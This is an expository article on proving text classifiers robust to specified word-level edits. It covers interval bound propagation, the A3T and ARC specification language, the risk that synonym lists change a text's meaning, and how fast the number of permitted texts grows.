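# Certifying text classifiers against programmable sets of word-level transformations

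## Text classifiers, small edits and proofs of robustness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news story. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They can be accurate on ordinary text and still change the label when someone replaces, deletes, repeats or reorders a few words without altering the meaning. In certification, a user specifies which edits to allow and how often, and a certification method tries to prove that the classifier gives the correct label to every text those edits can produce.

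Because edits can be combined, a sentence with ten replaceable words and two synonyms for each already has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and checking them one by one soon takes too much computation. Methods that avoid checking each version use approximations, which may be too loose to prove that a robust classifier is robust. Sometimes no proof exists because the classifier fails on one of the versions. A missing certificate can therefore result from too little computing power, loose approximations or a fragile model, and it is often hard to tell which.

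### How a network reads a sentence

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a text classifier first turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts from GloVe, a public set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word. Words with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Certification relies on this because one small region of space can then cover a word and all its synonyms, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*.

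What happens next depends on the architecture. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, present the recurrent network as one way of representing time in language. It reads the embeddings one at a time and carries a state, itself a vector, from each word to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the recurrent design that matters most for certification. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th word and $h_i$ for the state after that word,

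$$h_i = \text{LSTM}(x_i, h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

For "to the movie", the network computes $h_1$ from "to" and the zero state, $h_2$ from "the" and $h_1$, and $h_3$ from "movie" and $h_2$. A last layer turns the final state into one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Each step uses gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the state, to control how much old content is kept and how much new content is added. Since each state depends on the one before it, changing the second word can change $h_2$, $h_3$ and the scores.

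A convolutional network applies the same small function to every window of a few neighbouring words and then pools the results, so it carries no such state from word to word.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021), which introduced the certification method ARC, gives examples of harmful edits. A normally trained model correctly labels "this is pretty dicey material .", a sentence from a film review, as negative. Replacing "is" with "becomes" and repeating both "pretty" and the full stop gives "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material . .", which is clumsy but still clearly negative, yet the same model labels it positive. Another example is more convincing because the edited text stays fluent. The label for a complaint about "an astonishing lack of passion" flips to positive when the phrase becomes "an astounding absence of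 passion".

Both sentences come from SST2, one of four datasets that recur in this work:

- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds sentences from film reviews, each with its grammatical tree and one of five sentiment labels.
- SST2 reduces the labels of SST to positive and negative, with 67,349 training and 1,821 test examples.
- IMDB holds whole film reviews, often hundreds of words long, with the same two labels.
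- AG News holds news articles on four topics, with 30,000 training and 1,900 test examples per topic.

### What a certificate has to show

Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for a text and $y$ for its correct label. The perturbation space $S(x)$ is the set of all texts that the permitted edits can produce from $x$, including $x$ itself. (The user describes $S$ as a list of match-and-replace rules, each with a cap on its number of uses.) The classifier is robust on $x$ when

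$$\forall z \in S(x): \; F(z) = y.$$

A certificate is a proof of this condition for one input. It does not cover other reviews in the test set or edits outside $S$.

It helps to turn the condition into a single number. Let the loss $L(z, y)$ be the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that it is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. The worst-case loss is the largest value that any permitted text reaches:

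$$\max_{z \in S(x)} L(z, y).$$

If it is negative, the classifier is robust on $x$. Computing it exactly generally requires checking every text in $S(x)$, and there are two ways to avoid this.

An attack looks at only some of the texts. HotFlip, the attack most used in these experiments, takes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which small changes to the embeddings raise it fastest) and uses it to guess which edits will do the most damage. Whatever text it comes up with is a member of $S(x)$, so the loss on that text cannot exceed the maximum over all of $S(x)$. An attack therefore bounds the worst-case loss from below. An over-approximation works from the other side. It replaces $S(x)$ with a larger set that is easier to compute with, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. If $z'$ is the text that the attack found and $u$ is the bound from the over-approximation, then

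$$L(z', y) \;\le\; \max_{z \in S(x)} L(z, y) \;\le\; u.$$

If the left side is positive, we have found a text that breaks the classifier. If $u$ is negative, the classifier is certified robust. If the left side is negative and $u$ is positive, the question remains undecided. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) warn that either estimate can be very inaccurate. They based their training method, A3T, on the observation that the two estimates are inaccurate for different kinds of edit.

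The same ordering carries over from one text to a whole test set. Attack accuracy is the share of test texts that an attack fails to break. Certified accuracy is the share for which a given method finds a certificate. Between them lies exhaustive accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted edit, which one finds by checking them all. For $n$ test texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is

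$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\forall z \in S(x_i): F(z) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So long as the attack stays inside the perturbation space,

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{exhaustive} \;\le\; \text{attack accuracy}.$$

Ordinary accuracy on unedited text lies above exhaustive accuracy too, since $x$ belongs to $S(x)$.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained a convolutional network on film-review sentences and allowed up to three synonym replacements. The network's ordinary accuracy was 81.7%, its accuracy under the HotFlip attack 77.2% and its exhaustive accuracy 76.5%. Its certified accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues quote in the ARC paper, was only 44.5%. The five-point gap between ordinary and exhaustive accuracy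 is real fragility. The 32-point gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy comes from sentences that the network classifies correctly in every allowed version but for which the method cannot prove this.

Testing with an attack can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating robustness. Huang and colleagues also tested networks that read characters, allowing up to three typos, each of which replaces a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. One network had undergone adversarial training, which in this case meant training on examples generated by the HotFlip attack. Its ordinary accuracy was 79.0%, and its accuracy under HotFlip was 74.9%, but its exhaustive accuracy was only 25.8%. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 permitted versions, and Huang and colleagues found by brute force that replacing "seen" with "sern" changed a prediction that HotFlip had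 failed to change.

### Interval bound propagation

The usual way to get the upper bound $u$ is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound and carries out the network's arithmetic on the bounds. This is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on descriptions of sets of inputs instead of single inputs.

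At the input, the interval has to cover a word and all its permitted replacements. If embeddings had only one coordinate, with "movie" at 0.1 and "film" at 0.15, the interval [0.1, 0.15] would cover both. With 300 coordinates, each one gets its own interval, and together the intervals form a box. The method first loses precision here, because the box also contains many points that don't correspond to any word.

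The bounds then pass through the network layer by layer. Albarghouthi works through a tiny network with two inputs, $a$ in [0, 1] and $b$ in [2, 3]. The first step computes $2a + b$. Its smallest value is 2·0 + 2 = 2 and its largest is 2·1 + 3 = 5, so the result lies in [2, 5]. The second step applies ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends is enough to show that the output also lies in [2, 5] for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

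The bounds in that example were exact because each input entered the calculation only once. Now suppose a network computes $h - h$ for some $h$ in [0, 1], which is always 0. Interval arithmetic first bounds $-h$ by [−1, 0], then adds the lower and upper ends of the two intervals to get [−1, 1]. It doesn't track that both intervals came from the same $h$, so the result allows for the first copy being 1 while the second is 0. Real networks reuse quantities all the time, and each reuse can loosen the bounds in this way.

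LSTMs need one more rule, since their gates multiply two uncertain numbers. Jia and colleagues supplied a rule that computes the four products of the intervals' end points and keeps the smallest and the largest. Multiplying [−1, 1] by [−3, −2] gives the products 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the resulting interval is [−3, 3].

Finally, the method compares the bounds on the labels' scores. If the lower bound for the correct label is above the upper bound for every other label, the worst-case loss is negative and the certificate is complete. If the scores of two labels lie in [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], the intervals overlap and there is no certificate, even if no permitted text produces a tie. The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice, however many texts the perturbation space contains.

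### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input on which some permitted edit fools the classifier. Interval bound propagation is sound because its bounds at every step contain all the values that can occur. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, call a method complete if its refusal to certify guarantees that a harmful input exists. Interval bound propagation is incomplete because, when it fails to certify an input, the classifier may be fragile or the bounds may be loose, and the method does not show which. The survey also distinguishes deterministic certificates from probabilistic ones, which are allowed a small, preset chance of error.

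Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so all known methods can need time exponential in the size of the network. They describe the field's main obstacle as a trade-off between scalability and tightness. Text has an advantage over images here because its perturbation spaces are finite, so enumeration is both sound and complete, and researchers can run it when the space is small. Comparing certified accuracy with the exhaustive accuracy found by enumeration shows, at least for small sets of edits, how much of a poor certified accuracy is due to the certification method.

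### Substitution certificates in 2019

Two groups brought interval bounds to text classifiers in the same year. Huang and colleagues certified convolutional networks against a limited number of synonym or character replacements. Jia and colleagues allowed every word in a review to change at once, each to one of at most eight close neighbours. They covered convolutional networks, LSTMs, simpler models that average the word vectors, and an attention model for a task that compares two sentences.

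Both groups ran into the same difficulty. On a network that had trained in the ordinary way, the bounds were so loose that they proved next to nothing. The remedy was to make the bound part of the training. For each example the network minimises a weighted sum of its normal loss and the upper bound on its worst-case loss,

$$(1 - \kappa)\, L(x, y) + \kappa\, u(x, y),$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 setting the balance. (In training, the loss is usually a smooth measure of error, such as cross-entropy, in place of the plain difference of scores.) This pushes the network towards correct answers on edited text and, just as importantly, towards weights for which interval arithmetic stays tight. The results of Jia and colleagues on 1,000 IMDB reviews show how much depends on it. Their attack was a genetic algorithm that keeps a pool of edited reviews and repeatedly alters and recombines them.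 Data augmentation means adding random edited copies to the training set.

| Network | Training | Attack accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional | data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional | with interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM | ordinary | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | data augmentation | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | with interval bounds | 64.7 | 63.0 |

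For the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, the two measures nearly agree, so its true robustness is known to within a point. For the one trained on augmented data, true robustness could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. There is less uncertainty about the ordinary networks, because the attack succeeds on more than nine reviews in ten and even a better proof method could certify only some of the rest.

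Computing the certificates for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack on the same reviews ran for over three hours. But the certificates came with a drop in accuracy on unedited reviews, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network. LSTMs did worse than convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues suspected this was because LSTMs process a review in a long chain of steps from first word to last, and the bounds can become looser along the chain.

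The position of the embeddings also affected how much could be certified. Huang and colleagues could verify up to 33.2% more examples when they switched to embeddings that pull synonyms closer together. Jia and colleagues trained their network to rearrange the word vectors before drawing the boxes, and without that step they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

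All of this depends on substitutions keeping word positions fixed. When the only edit is to replace a word, the $i$-th word of every permitted text is either the $i$-th word of the original or one of its listed replacements, so one box per position covers every permitted text. Deleting "the" from "to the movie" breaks the scheme because "movie" moves from third place to second, every later word also moves up one place, and the text becomes one word shorter than the network's row of boxes. Repeating a word moves later words back one place and makes the text one word too long. Neither 2019 method could certify the edits in the "dicey" example, and Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work.

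## A language for stating which edits are allowed

The 2019 certificates cover only substitutions. In the A3T paper, Zhang and colleagues separated the choice of edits from the method by designing a small language in which the user specifies the permitted edits. They used it again a year later for ARC. A single specification can combine edits that change a text's length with edits that don't.

### Transformations and specifications

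A transformation $T$ is a pair $(\varphi, f)$. The match function $\varphi$ takes a sequence of words and returns 1 if the transformation may edit that sequence and 0 otherwise. The replace function $f$ takes a matching sequence and returns the set of sequences that may replace it. A transformation that turns "movie" into "film" or "movies" has $\varphi(\text{movie}) = 1$, $\varphi = 0$ for every other input, and $f(\text{movie}) = \{\text{film}, \text{movies}\}$. A transformation that deletes "to" and "the" has a $\varphi$ that returns 1 on those two words and an $f$ that returns $\{\epsilon\}$, where $\epsilon$ is the empty sequence. The units can be characters instead of words, which is useful for modeling typos. In practice $\varphi$ is a regular expression, a standard notation for text patterns.

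A specification lists transformations, each with a budget:

$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}.$$

The appendix of the A3T paper gives four conditions that settle which texts belong to $S(x)$. Let $x = x_1 \dots x_m$. A text $y$ is in $S(x)$ if one can pick $k$ places in $x$, in order from left to right, where the $i$-th place runs from word $l_i$ to word $r_i$ and receives transformation $T_{j_i}$, such that:

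1. Every match is valid: $\varphi_{j_i}(x_{l_i} \dots x_{r_i}) = 1$ for each $i$.
2. No two matches overlap: $r_i < l_{i+1}$.
3. The matches respect the budgets: each transformation $T_j$ appears at most $\delta_j$ times among the $k$ places.
4. All replacements happen in parallel on the original text. With $w_i \in f_{j_i}(x_{l_i} \dots x_{r_i})$ for each place,

$$y = x_1 \dots x_{l_1 - 1}\, w_1\, x_{r_1 + 1} \dots x_{l_k - 1}\, w_k\, x_{r_k + 1} \dots x_m.$$

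Picking no places ($k = 0$) leaves $x$ unchanged, so the original text always belongs to its own perturbation space. Matches can be adjacent, since the second condition only forbids them from sharing a word. If "are" and "at" count as stop words (common function words), a deletion budget of one allows "They at school" and "They are school" as edits of "They are at school", and a budget of two also allows "They school".

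"This house is nice" shows the conditions working on two transformations at once. The first replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", the second swaps two adjacent vowels, and each has a budget of one. Because the swap acts inside words, the units here are characters. "Nice" occurs once, at characters 15 to 18. The only two vowels that stand next to each other are the "ou" of "house", at characters 7 and 8. The two matches don't overlap, so each can be used or left alone independently of the other. That gives three choices for "nice" and two for "house", hence six texts:

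| | "house" unchanged | "ou" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| "nice" unchanged | This house is nice | This huose is nice |
| "nice" → "enjoyable" | This house is enjoyable | This huose is enjoyable |
| "nice" → "pleasant" | This house is pleasant | This huose is pleasant |

"This house is plaesant" is not in the table because the first condition requires matches to be in the original text, and the vowels "ea" appear only after the replacement. Raising both budgets to two would change nothing, because each transformation can apply in only one place.

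In the ARC paper, Zhang and colleagues add the restriction that each transformation must have a fixed match length $s$ and a fixed output length $t$. This means $\varphi$ is defined on sequences of exactly $s$ words, and every sequence that $f$ returns has exactly $t$ words. The number of each kind of edit then determines the length of the edited text. For example, two deletions and one duplication always make it one word shorter. ARC uses this to track how far it has read in the original.

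The restriction has a small drawback. Because "enjoyable" has nine letters and "pleasant" has eight, the rule for "nice" must be split into two transformations with separate budgets at the character level. The result is the same for "This house is nice". But if a text contains "nice" twice, two budgets of one allow both occurrences to change, whereas the single rule allowed only one.

### Writing common edits in this form

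The word-level edits that matter most for certification all fit the fixed-length form. In the table, $w$ and $v$ stand for words.

| Edit | $s$ | $t$ | $\varphi$ returns 1 for | $f$ returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | 1 | 1 | any word on a synonym list | the synonyms listed for it |
| Stop-word deletion | 1 | 0 | "and", "the", "a", "to", "of" | $\{\epsilon\}$ |
| Duplication | 1 | 2 | any word $w$ | $\{w\,w\}$ |
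| Insertion | 1 | 2 | any word $w$ | $w\,v$ for every $v$ on a list |
| Adjacent swap | 2 | 2 | any two words $w\,v$ | $\{v\,w\}$ |

The five stop words come from the A3T experiments. Those experiments took synonyms from PPDB, a public database of paraphrases, and let each word change only to its closest synonym with the same part of speech.

An insertion rule has to match an existing word and replace it with itself plus a new one. The rule $f(w) = \{w\,v\}$ cannot insert anything before the first word of the text, so a user who wants that must also add $v\,w$ to the output. Synonym swaps and adjacent swaps preserve length ($s = t$), and the other three do not.

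The edited "dicey" review from the previous section differs from the original by one synonym swap and two duplications, each at a separate place. It therefore belongs to the space defined by $\{(T_{\text{Dup}}, 2), (T_{\text{SubSyn}}, 2)\}$, where Dup stands for duplication and SubSyn for synonym swap.

Each transformation has its own budget, and the language has no direct way to cap the total number of edits. The specification just given allows up to four. A user who wants at most two edits of any kind can certify three specifications separately: up to two duplications, up to two synonym swaps, and up to one of each. Every text with at most two edits lies in one of these three spaces, so the three certificates together cover all such texts.

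In the software package that Zhang and colleagues released with A3T, a specification is a short Python list such as `[(Sub(True), 2), (Ins(), 2), (Del(), 2)]`. Users can define further transformations by writing two functions, `get_pos` for matching and `transformer` for replacing. The package is slightly more general than the formal definition because `get_pos` receives the whole text and returns the positions where the edit may apply, whereas $\varphi$ depends only on the sequence it might match. Seeing the whole text matters for synonyms, because whether "watch" is a noun or a verb depends on the surrounding words.

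### What the rules exclude

The fourth condition rules out chains of edits. If "film" is a listed synonym of "movie" and "picture" is a listed synonym of "film", a budget of two substitutions still does not allow "movie" to become "picture", because the original text contains no "film" to match. The condition also rules out duplicating a word and then replacing one of the copies.

Jia and colleagues made the same choice for substitutions because of two problems with the genetic attack they built on. That attack changed one word at a time and used the altered text to determine which changes were permitted next. One substitution could then allow or forbid another, which made the set of reachable texts hard to define, and repeated changes to the same word let its meaning drift. They also took a vocabulary of 50,000 words and grouped all words connected by a chain of close neighbours. One group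 contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A certificate covering unlimited chains would have to show that the classifier gives a review the same label after "excellent" has become "terrible".

Some testing tools let users chain edits. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service that applies one edit per call, and the user can pass the result to the next call. The order of the edits then matters: capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different result. Chaining works well for testing a model on one edited text at a time, but a proof about all permitted texts would have to match every rule again on every intermediate text.

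The ban on chains restricts the notation more than it restricts what a user can allow. A user who wants "picture" as a replacement for "movie" can add it directly to the list for "movie". Having to write the replacement down also gives the user a chance to notice if it is a bad one.

The second condition, on overlaps, has a similar purpose. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, a doctoral thesis that brings A3T and ARC together, explains that it guarantees that each unit of the input takes part in only one transformation, which the certification methods later exploit. It limits reordering severely. Take four words $a\,b\,c\,d$ and an unlimited budget of adjacent swaps. The possible matches are $ab$, $bc$ and $cd$, and the only two that can be used together are $ab$ and $cd$. The reachable orders are

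$$abcd, \quad bacd, \quad acbd, \quad abdc, \quad badc,$$

which is 5 of the 24 possible ones. If swaps could be chained, they would reach all 24. Here no word can move more than one place, however large the budget.

A wider window allows more reordering. A transformation with $s = t = 3$ can match any three consecutive words and return all their other orders, so a word can move up to two places. The language can also express free reordering of a whole text, but the window must then be as long as the text. In ARC's form, this requires a different transformation for every text length, and $f$ has to list every other order of the words, which for ten words means more than 3.6 million.

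A user can similarly allow any vocabulary word $v$ to be inserted after any word $w$ of the text by letting $f(w)$ contain $w\,v$ for every $v$. With the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues, $f$ would return 50,000 sequences at each position. A rule that inserts one of only a dozen adverbs is far more manageable.

Edits that have to agree with each other are also hard to express, because each replacement depends only on its own match and $S(x)$ contains every combination within the budgets. Replacing "funny" with "amusing" in "a funny film" gives "a amusing film", since a separate rule for "a" cannot depend on whether "funny" was replaced. A two-word rule from "a funny" to "an amusing" solves this case, but a rule that renames a character consistently throughout a long review would need a window that covers every mention of the name.

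Programs do not always follow the four conditions exactly. For one baseline in the A3T paper, Zhang and colleagues apply the second transformation to a random output of the first, so the edits are chained. If the first step duplicates "film" and the second replaces one of the copies, the result lies outside $S(x)$. This affects only that baseline's training examples, not any certificate. Zhang's thesis reports that an earlier version of the ARC code included some texts with three duplications in the space for a budget of two, and it corrects the results. A certificate for too large a space is still valid for the smaller one but is harder to obtain, so the error made ARC look weaker than it was.

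### A specification for film reviews

Most experiments combine two or three generic edits. The ARC paper also contains a specification for one kind of text, called $S_{\text{review}}$, which Zhang and colleagues wrote after looking at the most frequent phrases in a training set of film reviews. It has five transformations:

| Transformation | Edit | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Review1 | replace one of "this is", "this 's", "it is", "it 's" with another | 1 |
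| Review2 | replace one of "the movie", "the film", "this movie", "this film", "a movie", "a film" with another, or one of "the movies", "the films", "these movies", "these films" with another | 1 |
| Review3 | delete "one of" from "one of the most ..." or "one of the ...est" | 1 |
| Review4 | duplicate a question mark or an exclamation mark | 1 |
| SubSyn | replace a word with a synonym | 2 |

(The datasets treat "'s" and punctuation marks as separate words, hence the spaces.) All five fit the fixed-length form. The first two replace two words with two words. Review3 can match four words, such as "one of the most", and return the last two. The specification permits up to six edits in one text, four of them tied to particular phrases.

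Applying Review1, Review3 and Review4 together to "this is one of the funniest films !" gives "it 's the funniest films ! !". The result is ungrammatical, because deleting "one of" leaves a plural noun where the sentence needs a singular, but it is still plainly positive.

Lists like these are short enough to read through, so gaps and mistakes are easy to find. The "...est" pattern matches "best" and "funniest" but not "worst", so the rule covers "one of the best films" but not "one of the worst films". Review2 treats "a film" and "the film" as interchangeable, but they often aren't. "I have never seen a film so dull" makes a different claim from "I have never seen the film so dull", although a reader would probably call both negative.

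### When a permitted edit changes the meaning

The four conditions do not require an edit to preserve meaning. A user could list "bad" as a replacement for "good", and the conditions would still define a perturbation space. Zhang and colleagues intend $S(x)$ to be a set of texts that should all receive the same label, and the user is responsible for making that true.

An allowed edit has to preserve only the correct label, which is somewhat easier than preserving the full meaning. In an example from the A3T paper, a normally trained model classifies a review that praises "a dream cast of solid female talent" as positive. Two synonym swaps turn the phrase into "a dreaming casting of solid female talent", and the model's classification changes to negative. The new text is bad English, but a reader can still tell that it is praise, so the negative classification is a mistake.

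Replacements taken from synonym lists often fail even this weaker standard. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) studied an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense. Among 26,600 words that the attack replaced in AG News articles, only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the article. Another 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits and "urge" does not, though WordNet lists both under "recommend". The part-of-speech check in the A3T experiments would not catch this error, since "urge" is a verb, as "recommend" is.

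Word vectors did no better as a source of synonyms. Chiang and Lee took each word's 30 nearest neighbours in embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. Jia and colleagues drew their substitutions from embeddings of this type, but they used at most eight neighbours, limited the distance, and filtered out unlikely sentences with a language model.

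These figures do not measure the PPDB lists behind A3T and ARC. They are also strict, because Chiang and Lee use WordNet as the standard, and a word missing from WordNet's list can still leave the topic of a news article or the verdict of a review unchanged. But human ratings support the same conclusion. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated word replacements from several attacks. For every attack, they tended to disagree that the replacements preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

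Earlier evaluations were more favourable, perhaps partly because of the question people were asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that people may call two sentences "similar" just because they differ in a few words. It recommends asking instead whether the edit preserves the meaning, and accepting the edit only if the average answer is at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

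Like replacing a word with a synonym, deleting a single stop word can change a text's meaning, even though the deletion looks like a harmless typo. "The film has a few laughs" is mild praise, but without "a" it becomes "The film has few laughs", which is a complaint. Tran measured how often a language model judged that edits had kept a text's meaning. The rate was 1.00 for formatting changes and 0.74 for word-level edits, which include dropped stop words, typos and synonyms. Tran used only six input texts, so the second figure is a rough indication at best.

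Edits that are acceptable alone can be unacceptable together, so a user who checks the rules one at a time can miss a problem. Suppose a synonym list offers "little" for "bit", and the input is "there is a bit of charm here". Deleting "a" gives "there is bit of charm here", deleting "of" gives "there is a bit charm here", and replacing "bit" gives "there is a little of charm here". All three results are clumsy but still mildly positive. Together, the three edits give "there is little charm here", which is fluent and negative. The specification $\{(T_{\text{DelStop}}, 2), (T_{\text{SubSyn}}, 2)\}$, one of the standard ones in the A3T and ARC experiments, allows this combination because it permits up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym swaps.

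Automatic checks on the finished text don't help much either. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news articles and compared the results with the originals using a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. Even with random common words as replacements, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often accept anything above about 0.85 or an even lower threshold. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms. Careful lists and small budgets are therefore the main protection.

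If the specification allows an edit that changes the correct label, a certificate can prove that the classifier is wrong. This happens when some $z$ in $S(x)$ has $O(z) \neq y$, where $O(z)$ is the label that a careful reader would give to $z$. A certificate for $x$ then proves that the classifier mislabels $z$. For example, if "a" can be deleted, a classifier certified on the positive sentence "The film has a few laughs" must also call "The film has few laughs" positive. Certified accuracy counts this as a success. A classifier that correctly changes its answer loses its certificate, and exhaustive accuracy counts this as a failure. Some of what these measures count as fragility may therefore be correct behaviour under a faulty specification.

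Training for robustness can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter, including changes outside the specification. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT, a transformer model, on sentences with random synonym swaps, using a method designed for certification. Synonym attacks then succeeded on 11% of examples, down from 37%. But when they replaced a single word with its opposite, which usually changes the correct answer, BERT wrongly kept its old answer 63% of the time, up from 57%. For RoBERTa, a related model, that rate rose from 56% to 67%. BERT's ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the problem.

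Chen and colleagues chose tasks that compare two sentences because replacing one word with its opposite is likely to change the answer in those tasks. The effect may be smaller for film reviews. As a remedy, they trained the model on both kinds of edit so that it would treat synonyms alike and opposites differently. One version of this training lowered BERT's failure rate on opposites to 34%, but synonym attacks then succeeded on 26% of examples, more than twice as often as after training on synonyms alone.

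Changing the specification can also fix a faulty rule. The stop-word rule could match "a" together with the next word, exclude "a few" and "a little", and otherwise return only the next word, so that $s = 2$ and $t = 1$. The match then covers the next word, so the no-overlap condition prevents a synonym swap on that word in the same text. A matching function like `get_pos`, which receives the whole text, can check the next word while matching only "a".

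## How quickly the number of permitted texts grows

The size of a perturbation space depends on how many places in the text each transformation matches, how many replacements it offers at each place, and its budget. These numbers determine how many texts a certificate has to cover, and so whether a computer could check them all.

### Counting the texts

Take a transformation that edits single words. Suppose it matches $a$ words of the text, offers $m$ replacements for each, and has budget $\delta$. To edit exactly $k$ words, one first picks the $k$ words, which can be done in $\binom{a}{k}$ ways, and then picks one of $m$ replacements for each, in $m^k$ ways. Since $k$ can be anything from 0 to $\delta$, the number of texts is

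$$|S(x)| = \sum_{k=0}^{\delta} \binom{a}{k}\, m^k.$$

Without a budget, $k$ runs up to $a$ and the sum becomes $(m+1)^a$, because each word independently either stays or takes one of its $m$ replacements. For ten words with two synonyms each, a budget of two cuts the total from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 texts to 1 + 20 + 180 = 201.

The formula matches the count in Huang and colleagues' keyboard-typo experiment, which leaves out the unedited sentence. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters. With one possible typo per letter and at most three typos, it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 edited versions.

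The formula counts choices of edits, and two choices sometimes produce the same text. For example, duplicating either "very" in "very very good" produces "very very very good". The number of distinct texts can therefore be slightly smaller than the formula gives.

When two transformations match different words, every choice for one can go with every choice for the other, so their counts multiply. Consider a sentence of 20 words in which 8 are deletable stop words, 10 others have one synonym each, and 2 cannot change. Deleting a word counts as a single replacement, by the empty sequence, so $m = 1$ for both transformations. With a budget of two for each,

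$$(1 + 8 + 28) \times (1 + 10 + 45) = 37 \times 56 = 2{,}072.$$

With a budget of four for each,

$$(1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70) \times (1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210) = 163 \times 386 = 62{,}918.$$

If both transformations can match the same word, simple multiplication counts too much, because two matches may not overlap. Suppose the user permits two duplications instead of two deletions, and any of the 20 words can be duplicated. After $j$ synonym swaps, only $20 - j$ words remain available for duplication, so the total is

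$$\sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j} \sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{20-j}{i} = 211 + 1{,}910 + 7{,}740 = 9{,}861.$$

Multiplying would have given 11,816. By either count, there are several times more permitted texts than with deletions, because duplication applies to every word and deletion to only eight.

### Growth with and without budgets

For a long text and a fixed budget, the last term of the sum dominates, and it is close to $m^\delta a^\delta / \delta!$. The number of matching words $a$ usually rises in proportion to the length $N$ of the text, so the count grows like $N^\delta$. With several transformations the exponents add, and the count grows like $N^{\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n}$. The growth is therefore polynomial in $N$, with the total budget as the exponent, whereas without budgets it is exponential.

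Doubling the example sentence to 40 words, with 16 deletable words and 20 that have a synonym, shows the difference:

| Budgets (deletions, synonyms) | 20 words | 40 words | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2,072 | 28,907 | 14 |
| 4, 4 | 62,918 | 15,595,332 | 248 |
| unlimited | 262,144 | 68,719,476,736 | 262,144 |

The first two factors are close to 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁸ = 256, as expected from the exponents. In the unlimited case, doubling the length squares the count.

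Polynomial growth can still be fast because the exponent is the total budget, so a user who raises the budgets soon loses most of the benefit. Raising a budget from $\delta$ to $\delta + 1$ adds a term $m(a - \delta)/(\delta + 1)$ times as large as the last one. With 10 matching words and one synonym each, the third edit adds 8/3 times as many texts as the second, and with 205 letters and one typo each, it adds about 68 times as many.

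### Sizes in published experiments

Letters outnumber words, so character edits produce much larger spaces than word edits. Huang and colleagues report the largest space in each test set:

| Texts and edits | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, keyboard typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, keyboard typos | 722 | 260,282 | not reported |

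The formula reproduces both rows for typos if the longest texts have 205 and 721 editable characters. It gives about 62 million for the missing entry.

The A3T experiments combine transformations. For a sentence of 56 tokens (words and punctuation marks), up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym swaps produce at most 68,002 texts, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their synonym rule offers only the closest synonym, so $m = 1$ again. The figure equals 562 × 121, where 562 is the number of ways to delete up to four of 11 words and 121 is the number of ways to replace up to two of 15 others. The total is modest because fewer than half of the tokens can change.

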